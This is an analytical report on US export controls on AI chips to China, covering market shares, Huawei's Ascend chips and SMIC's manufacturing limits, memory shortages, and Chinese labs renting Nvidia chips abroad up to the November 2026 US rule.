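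That detail may explain part of the disagreement. Firms have a reason to invent replacements for foreign components they can no longer buy, but losing foreign research partners leaves them less able to invent anything. Still, several other studies of the Entity List found that listed firms increased their research or patenting. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress. Han and colleagues found that Chinese firms in sectors more cut off from US technology produced more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market values.

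Listing does hurt the firms as businesses. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, estimate that it reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. They found no significant change in solvency and concluded that listing makes firms smaller without, on average, driving them out of business. The conclusion about survival is less secure because they had usable data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms and included only those with at least three years of accounts after listing. A company that collapsed within a year or two would have been left out.

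Despite their disagreements, the 2007 study and the World Bank study both found more patenting further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues describe a modest increase among Chinese firms in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields used. This finding is the most relevant to AI chips because Alibaba and ByteDance resemble the importers that lost a foreign product, while Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, resemble the domestic suppliers that could replace it.

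The comparison supports the claim that US restrictions sped up China's move away from American chips, but its percentages can't be applied to this case. The 2007 rule covered a wide range of dual-use goods, and most suppliers of those goods were not under US sanctions. Huawei is on the Entity List, and US rules also restrict its access to foreign factories, chipmaking tools and memory, so Washington was making Huawei's chips harder to produce while increasing demand for them.

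### Did the controls give Chinese chipmakers a market?

This claim has the strongest support. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's. China might benefit from having a local supplier, but a company that bought the chips would end up with slower products and have to rewrite its software. Chinese chip designers needed large customers to fund the next generation of chips and find the faults in the current one.

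The controls changed that calculation, because a company that waited for Nvidia might get nothing. CSIS argues that the controls aligned Chinese customers' demand with Chinese suppliers' plans, which years of official pressure had failed to do.

Supply-chain records show the same switch. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced the suppliers of Chinese companies on Washington's export-control lists. After being listed, the companies lost American suppliers and gained new Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they had replaced the Americans quickly. They also appear to have bought more from other foreign companies that sold comparable technology.

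American suppliers went further than the law required. After Washington listed one of their Chinese customers, they ended relationships with other, unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than comparable suppliers did. They also formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared future controls, or that an unlisted buyer would resell their goods to a listed one. Chinese chipmakers could therefore gain customers that Washington had never restricted. The American suppliers did not find replacement customers elsewhere and together lost about $130 billion in stock-market value.

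For AI chips, the change in market share has been large. Huang's 95% is his own figure for the years before the controls. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) cites the research company IDC, which put Nvidia's share in 2025 at 55% of about 4 million accelerator cards and the Chinese makers' share at nearly 41%. For the first half of 2026, IDC put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The IDC figures are shares of units shipped, so a weak chip counts the same as a strong one. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work.

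US bans were the first to limit Nvidia's sales in China. From September 2025, the Chinese government also kept out chips that Washington allowed, beginning with the RTX Pro 6000D. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to both governments.

These two causes are connected. Beijing could have restricted Nvidia at any time after 2014, but doing so would have deprived Chinese companies of the world's best chips when they had no adequate substitute. The US controls did not force Beijing to close the market, but once they had barred the best chips, China lost much less by refusing the weakened ones. By the time the H200 was offered, Chinese suppliers had also had several years of guaranteed demand.

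### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what China would have done without controls after 2022. The economic studies address this by comparing firms within China, but the AI chip controls apply to the whole country, so every large Chinese AI company faced the same restrictions and any Chinese chip designer could gain from them.

Chinese policy changed at the same time, partly in response to the controls. If Beijing launches a fund after Washington tightens the rules, a researcher could count the fund as an effect of US policy or as the next stage of a programme that began in 2014. It is probably some of both, and an estimate of the controls' effect depends heavily on how the researcher counts it.

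Companies also act before a rule takes effect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, notes that Western media reported planned controls on high-bandwidth memory six months before Washington imposed them in December 2024. Huawei used the time to build a stockpile. Comparing Chinese imports before and after December would therefore mix the effects of the rule with those of the warning.

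Even a firm estimate of how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking would not prove that they backfired. Rhodium Group observed that US policymakers had come to treat faster Chinese self-reliance as "a given" and implicitly accepted this downside. The policymakers aimed to keep China's computing power below what it would have been with free access to American chips. The controls could still have achieved that if the additional Chinese chips did not make up for the lost imports.

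According to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, which implies a drop of about 530,000 from a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Huawei's growth therefore replaced at most about half of the Nvidia chips that China lost. This comparison doesn't account for differences in chip quality or the growth of other Chinese suppliers.

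### Was the problem strictness or unpredictability?

Jordamøn puts most of the blame on reversals in US policy. Reversals matter for the chips that Washington allows, because a Chinese buyer has to decide whether the permission will last. A ban on the best chips, by contrast, forces buyers to find another supplier even if the policy never changes.

Steady tightening of US controls was enough to make American supply look unsafe, and doubts about its reliability arose almost immediately. Five days after the first BIS rule, long before Washington reversed any of its decisions, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published an analysis headlined *Export Curbs Will Weigh on U.S. Firms as Chinese Customers Seek Reliable Alternatives* (2022). Another analysis, on the website The Republic of Agora (2024), describes Chinese companies as removing US technology from their supply chains partly in anticipation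 of future controls.

The H20 is the best test of whether Washington's reversals did damage beyond that of strict controls. By April 2025, after two and a half years of tightening, Chinese companies were still spending billions of dollars on the chip. After Washington blocked sales and then allowed them again, those companies bought very little. The chip had not changed, so strictness alone does not explain why demand failed to return.

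However, other things had also changed in those months, including the new licence requirement and China's questions about backdoors. A loss of trust could explain the collapse in sales, but so could official Chinese pressure on buyers. The RTX Pro 6000D is a reason to take the second explanation seriously, because Beijing rejected the chip even though Washington had never withdrawn permission for it.

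Even if US restrictions taught Beijing to stop buying American chips, Chinese companies kept trying to buy them. Some ordered the H200 in 2026, and a Reuters review reported in ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. The companies were willing to risk another reversal for better hardware. According to Jordamøn, Beijing told them to limit their Nvidia purchases to operations abroad, where a sudden loss of supply would do less harm to data centres in China.

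## Can Chinese-made chips replace American ones?

Chinese chips can already do much of the work that Chinese companies used to buy Nvidia chips for, especially running finished models. They are less suited to training large models, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them for both jobs. The main difficulties are printing the chips, supplying them with fast memory, connecting them in large groups and getting software written for Nvidia chips to run well on them. Designing the chips is a small part of the problem.

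### The newest Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei sells its current AI chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for the first stage of inference, processing the user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. The 950DT is for the second stage, generating the answer, which depends more on fast memory.

The Ascend figures below are Huawei's own, as reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The speeds for the RTX 5090D V2 are the highest that US rules allow for a gaming card without a licence.

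| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | 4-bit operations a second (trillions) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Not on Huawei's roadmap |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Not on Huawei's roadmap |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Under 600 | Under 1,200 | 24 GB | 1.3 TB/s | 575 W |
| H200 | 1,979 | No 4-bit mode | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
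| B300 | About 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,400 W |

The 950PR is faster than the RTX 5090D V2 and has more than five times its memory. Epoch AI considers the 950PR closest to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, the workstation chip whose Chinese version Beijing told companies to stop buying in September 2025. So at this level of performance, China was rejecting chips that its own chips could match, or soon would. Unlike an Ascend, though, the V2 was a card that a small lab could buy in a shop and use to run its Nvidia code unchanged, and it could also play games.

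The H200 is about twice as fast as either Ascend, though the 950DT comes close to it in memory. The B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is nearly seven times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia scheduled Blackwell's successor, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, and Epoch AI expects the per-chip gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei may catch up with the H200 sooner than American analysts expected. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, predicted that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived at the end of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei moved one version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) calls this the training version and puts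 it three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei says that each generation doubles the speed of the last, which would put the 960 level with the H200. But an earlier launch does not guarantee that Huawei will make the chip in large numbers.

### Design and manufacturing

Huawei's engineers were designing competitive AI chips before the US controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden and later wrote the CFR analysis, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's 2019 Ascend was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world. TSMC made that chip, but the US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei's engineers have since had to design for what SMIC can produce.

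SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones. Their light has a longer wavelength and cannot print the finest features in one pass. SMIC has to build up those layers in several passes, each of which takes machine time and has to line up with the ones before it. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin fits about 224 million. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC uses N+3 for the 950PR. Epoch AI expects the next version, N+4, to be only about 20% denser, and does not expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

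Defects limit how large a chip SMIC can afford to make. If they fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that escape them is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres are good. For an 800-square-millimetre die, the same process would yield only 12%.

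This helps explain why Huawei is replacing the 910C with the Ascend 950, which does less arithmetic on paper but can be made in larger numbers. Both chips contain two dies, but each die is about 400 square millimetres in the 950, compared with about 665 in the 910C. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies from each wafer.

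CFR saw the step backwards as a possible sign that most 910Cs had come from TSMC rather than SMIC. According to CFR, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a front company, and cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, so it is a better test of what Chinese factories can do.

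Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuitry, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that the method increased density by 54% on a 2026 phone chip. Large AI chips are harder to stack because they run much hotter and a defect in either layer can ruin the pair. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

### High-bandwidth memory

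Memory held back Huawei's output in 2026 more than processors did. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US controls have kept their latest products from Chinese chipmakers since December 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and expected the stockpile to run out in 2026.

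China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would expand from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, and Epoch AI uses these estimates.

The shortage probably explains why Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's bandwidth, and from a photograph said to show the chip, that it uses a slower memory, similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. That would let Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT, which needs it more.

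Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026. A quarter of those chips would use smuggled memory, though Epoch calls that figure highly speculative. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is about half the estimated supply for 2026, although DeepSeek need not take them all that year. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce.

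Huawei's memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but only 11 times in 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter more, because Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times in 2026.

### Links between chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, each of which can send about 400 gigabytes a second to the others. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second each. Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950s by the end of 2026.

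In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other chip at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this across a group as large as 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data travelling between pods has to share busier connections. The system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, has a formula for how fast the links need to be. V4 sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. For the larger model, V4-Pro, the chips can do this without waiting for data if:

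operations per second ÷ bytes per second over the links ≤ 6,144

An Ascend 950 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and its links carry about 10^12 bytes a second. The ratio is about 1,000 operations per byte, which is well within the limit, partly because the processor is slow.

Training also involves other kinds of traffic. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describe how they trained V4-Pro further on a CloudMatrix system. At first, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Traffic between experts made up only about a seventh of that, which fits DeepSeek's formula. Most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing data from one stage of the model to the next.

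McGuire thinks the links matter less than the number of chips. He says that when he was in government, analysts assumed Huawei could link chips without any loss and still concluded that it could not make enough. Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its smaller linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, AsiaOne reports, but it did not say how many chips they contained.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

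AI developers usually write their programs in general frameworks such as PyTorch. The framework runs each operation through a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, and programmers have been refining code for it since 2007. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. Developers can move a model built from common operations to Huawei's Ascend chips fairly easily, but new kinds of operations need new kernels, and without good ones the chips sit idle much of the time.

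The Shenzhen team measured how much computing capacity this can waste. With a publicly available training recipe, its chips used only 11.67% of their theoretical arithmetic capacity for useful work on the model. On the same hardware, the engineers raised that to 34.22%, almost three times as much, by dividing the work differently, rewriting slow kernels and building an AI agent to help tune them. But this took specialists who knew both the chip and the model in detail.

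The Ascend chip was inefficient on the newer parts of V4. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its main arithmetic units over 90% busy, but the kernels for sparse attention, which picks out the earlier parts of a text that the model should consult, left them mostly idle while the chip moved data. A lab that keeps inventing new model designs would face this problem repeatedly. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

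Huawei has since made the move easier. The Ascend 950 has hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascends lacked. RTHK (2026) carried a report in March that technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely because it responded faster and was more compatible with CUDA. Epoch AI also expects the chip shortage to help, since Chinese labs that have to use Ascends will find faults for Huawei to fix. Adoption is still limited, with Huawei counting 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026.

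### Did Ascend chips train DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Fortune (2026) reported that day that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train its new model. Huawei made a narrower claim, that its chips had handled part of the training of V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

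DeepSeek's technical report gives Fortune's version little support. It describes testing the method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but the speed-ups it reports are for inference and for generating practice answers during training. DeepSeek's published code for the method runs on CUDA.

Even on Huawei's account, Ascend's part in the training was small. The arithmetic needed to train such a model is roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

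- **V4-Pro:** 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations
- **V4-Flash:** 6 × 13 billion parameters × 32 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

V4-Flash needed only about a fifth of the total for the two models, and Huawei claimed a part of that fifth.

The evidence that Chinese chips can handle inference is much stronger. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei announced its whole line of linked Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to run V4. Tom's Hardware describes DeepSeek's own service as running on Ascend. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon could run V4 on the day of its release. TrendForce calls this a first for Chinese chips as a group, which had usually needed months to support a new model.

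The Shenzhen project came later and trained the finished V4 models further to solve planning and scheduling problems. According to Tom's Hardware, it used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The project did train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but this was a far smaller job than training the model from scratch.

Ascend chips probably have enough raw speed for the larger job. At the efficiency the Shenzhen team reached, 10,000 910Cs could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro in about six weeks. A real run would take longer, because larger clusters are usually less efficient and breakdowns interrupt the work. DeepSeek would also have to trust new software with its most expensive project. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic chips to run them.

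### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

CFR's projection estimates each company's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the performance of each chip, then divides Huawei's total by Nvidia's. To avoid underestimating Huawei, CFR included a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice what CFR considered likely. Huawei's total would still be only about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years.

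The same method works with Epoch AI's newer estimates for 2026, which put Huawei at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia at 5.9 million. Epoch AI counts in equivalents of the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about 0.8:

(1.07 million × 0.5) + (0.43 million × 0.8) ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia's average chip in 2026 is equivalent to nearly four H100s, which brings its total to about 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's total of 0.88 million is 3.8% of that.

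| Estimate | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's number of chips relative to Nvidia's | Average Huawei chip relative to Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| CFR, 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| CFR, 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% | 15% | 3.8% |

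The fifth column is the last column divided by the fourth. In CFR's projection, Huawei more than doubles its number of chips relative to Nvidia's, but its average chip falls behind even faster.

CFR's high scenario was more realistic than it appeared. CFR described its figure of 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. For 2026, Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million, halfway between CFR's likely and high scenarios. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to meet that forecast.

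Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of the 1.5 million, according to the report carried by RTHK, with full shipments starting in the second half of the year. Each chip has half the computing power of an H100, so together they would add only about 1.6% of Nvidia's computing power.

Huawei's share may not keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could supply about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference, its share would rise from 1.4% to 3.2%. Counting other companies would not improve China's position much. CFR calculated that Cambricon might add 12% to Huawei's total, while Google's chips alone would add 34% to Nvidia's.

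Nvidia's worldwide output is also a demanding standard for Huawei, which sells mostly in China. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, raised this with McGuire, who replied that Chinese demand was growing faster than Chinese production could. It is more useful to compare Huawei's output with what Washington might allow into China. Huawei's entire 2026 output has about as much computing power as 880,000 H200s. CFR considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s that year, which would provide more than three times as much.

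### Self-sufficient in some uses, short of chips overall

China can stop using American chips for a particular job once a domestic chip does it well enough and the buyers for that job get priority in supply. State-funded data centres are the simplest case, because the government requires them to use Chinese chips. They can run entirely on Chinese chips while private companies face shortages, since both draw on the same limited output.

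Running finished models is the easiest commercial use to switch to Chinese chips. A developer can adapt one model to Ascend and then serve millions of people with it, which spreads the cost of the new software. The Ascend's slower arithmetic also matters less when the chip spends most of its time reading memory. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

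Using Ascends for inference (answering users' questions) also frees a lab's remaining Nvidia chips for training, so the lab can buy more Chinese chips and still want every Nvidia chip it can get.

Signs of an overall shortage continued through 2026. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers had taken all available 910Cs and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. In September, Huawei said it could not meet demand at home and was limiting sales abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). McGuire thinks China might be able to support one serious competitor in its home market if it gave that company all its chips and supplied none abroad, but that China would still find it very hard to compete with the American AI industry.

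## Did Chinese companies stop using American chips after the ban?

After 15 May 2026, Chinese companies kept buying the Nvidia cards that US rules allowed and renting more powerful Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Some paid well over the normal price for chips that Washington had barred. The Financial Times reported in October that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. China's output of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still fell short of what its biggest technology companies wanted.

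The count of a million cards covers a whole year, so it probably includes purchases from before the ban. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, even though no H200 had arrived by mid-May. Gaming and workstation cards could account for many of those shipments.

What Washington and Beijing allowed differed from product to product, and companies adjusted their buying to fit:

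| Product | Washington | Beijing | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and similar chips, used in China | Barred | Favoured Chinese chips instead | Some reportedly bought or rented them anyway |
| H200 | Allowed with a licence | Blocked, with room for exceptions | Some placed orders, then withdrew |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Allowed | Reportedly blocked from 15 May | Had used it for small AI jobs |
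| RTX Pro 5500 | Allowed | Reportedly ready to approve it in September | Ordered millions |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Allowed until 19 November, then restricted | Reportedly steered Nvidia purchases abroad | Used them to train their best models |

### What black-market prices show

In June, banned Blackwell products were selling in China for about twice their normal price. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026), a summary of a report on the hardware site Wccftech, says the markup applied to both RTX cards and DGX machines, Nvidia's ready-built AI systems. It also says China had banned the entire Blackwell family for AI work, which is an overstatement because Chinese customs still let in the RTX 5080.

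By November the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the same $2.8 million a markup, which would mean buyers paid that much on top of the normal price.

The size of the premium depends on what the buyer got for $2.8 million. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips, which would normally cost about $2.9 million at the $40,000 per B300 that Epoch AI assumes, so the price of a full rack would include no premium. If the seller was using "rack" loosely for a single server with eight chips, the chips would normally cost about $320,000 and the buyer would be paying almost nine times as much. Downing's statement that prices had surged is therefore more informative than the $2.8 million figure.

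A premium shows that some buyers value a chip above its normal price, even though it may come without a warranty or technical support. The June buyers paid double for Nvidia's chips when they could have spent the same money on Chinese chips or waited for them.

A rising price doesn't show how many chips changed hands. The price can double whether a thousand buyers are competing for 500 chips or 100,000 buyers are competing for 50,000. A rising price also doesn't necessarily mean rising demand. If the authorities catch more shipments, chips become scarcer, so the price goes up while the number sold goes down.

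Figures for the volume of chips reaching China are rare. China Money Network's *Nvidia Rout Deepens as China Chip Allegations Put Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny* (2026) repeats an allegation that at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips went to China through shipments linked to one executive. That would buy nearly 190,000 B300s at $40,000 each, or a larger number of cheaper chips. The allegation is unproven, and without a list of products, the dollar figure gives only a rough idea of the computing power involved.

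In a smaller case, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover 256 chips. If they ran as efficiently as the Shenzhen team's Ascends, they would need more than nine months to do the training computation for a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A lab that wanted to train a larger model in a reasonable time needed far more chips, which it could get more easily abroad.

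### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

A company in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia chips for its data centre and sells time on them. A Chinese lab uploads its code and training data over the internet, runs the job remotely and downloads the trained model. The distance hardly slows the training, because the chips that constantly exchange results are all in the same building. The chips never enter China, so Chinese customs cannot block them. Until November 2026, US controls did not stop cloud companies from selling this service either.

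Reuters called this a crucial workaround for Chinese developers of cutting-edge models and said most of the data centres were in Southeast Asia, in a report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Large companies did this as well as start-ups. Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

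Renting also fitted Beijing's policy. If Jordamøn is right that Chinese officials told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, a lab could train a model on Nvidia chips in Johor and run it on Ascend chips in China without defying anyone.

The cost of a single training run is modest. At the Shenzhen team's efficiency, the computation for V4-Pro would take about 1.8 million B300 hours. The Business Times gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in November, so the run would cost about $13 million. That excludes experiments and failed runs, which can cost much more than the final run, but the lab can rent chips instead of buying a data centre.

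In July, Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, a model much larger than the Kimi K3 it had just released, and was looking for more Blackwell chips, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). By early November it was approaching European "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as using a loophole in US law, and Washington closed much of that loophole within two weeks.

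### Nvidia's limits on its customers

Nvidia had begun to restrict its Asian customers months earlier, under pressure from Washington. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had drawn up a white list of approved buyers and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. According to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), more than half of its previous customers there failed to qualify, though they could make changes and reapply. Over the previous two years, those three countries had come up most often in cases of chips diverted to forbidden buyers.

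The white list determined which companies could buy chips. In November Nvidia also told cloud providers among them to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. One provider told reporters that this limit would "definitely hurt business", Udinmwen writes. But a provider earning $51 million outside China could still earn $49 million from Chinese customers, and more if it found new customers elsewhere. Asian data centres were soon approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

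By then Nvidia was under heavy political pressure. On 29 October the New York Times had reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was steering Nvidia chips to China. According to the timeline in *AI and spies* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid the scandal that followed.

### The US rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Under earlier US rules, the need for a licence depended on where a chip was going and who owned the buyer. It now also depends on who the buyer's customers are, so chips for a Malaysian company can require a licence even if they will never leave Malaysia.

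Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits. This warning may matter more than the licence requirement itself, because cautious data-centre owners might drop Chinese customers whose use would have been lawful. American suppliers similarly ended relationships with Chinese companies that the US government had not listed.

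The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. But the market for AI chips changes quickly, and a few weeks of prices are not enough to isolate the effect of one rule.

### How much Chinese labs depended on foreign computing

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. By early December, it was still unclear whether Washington would enforce the rule strictly enough to cut off all access. Moonshot might also want to exaggerate the damage to get the rule softened, or play it down to reassure its investors. Its search for chips in Europe supports the claim that it could not easily find enough in China.

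Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The delay was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the US rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

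Z.AI's interim product suggests that labs might adapt by improving model design. The product, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November. Z.AI started from an existing 750-billion-parameter model and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match others three or four times that size, with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If the claim holds up in use, better design can make up for some of the missing hardware, although a lab with more chips could use the same design in a larger model.

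The largest companies also began to change their plans. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan, more than $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. AsiaOne reports that it is now considering giving Chinese suppliers as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips, and would give them most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. Alibaba, which had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas, is redirecting some of that money, partly to its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

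These plans show that six months after the May ban, three of China's biggest technology companies still had large Nvidia budgets for the following year. They started to cut those budgets when Washington restricted their access to chips abroad. By then, Beijing had been urging them to buy Chinese chips for more than a year, but that had less effect on those budgets.

The money may not buy an equal amount of Chinese computing power. Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and new US restrictions have made it harder for Chinese designers to use Samsung and TSMC. TSMC suspended some of the designers' advanced orders and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are many generations old.

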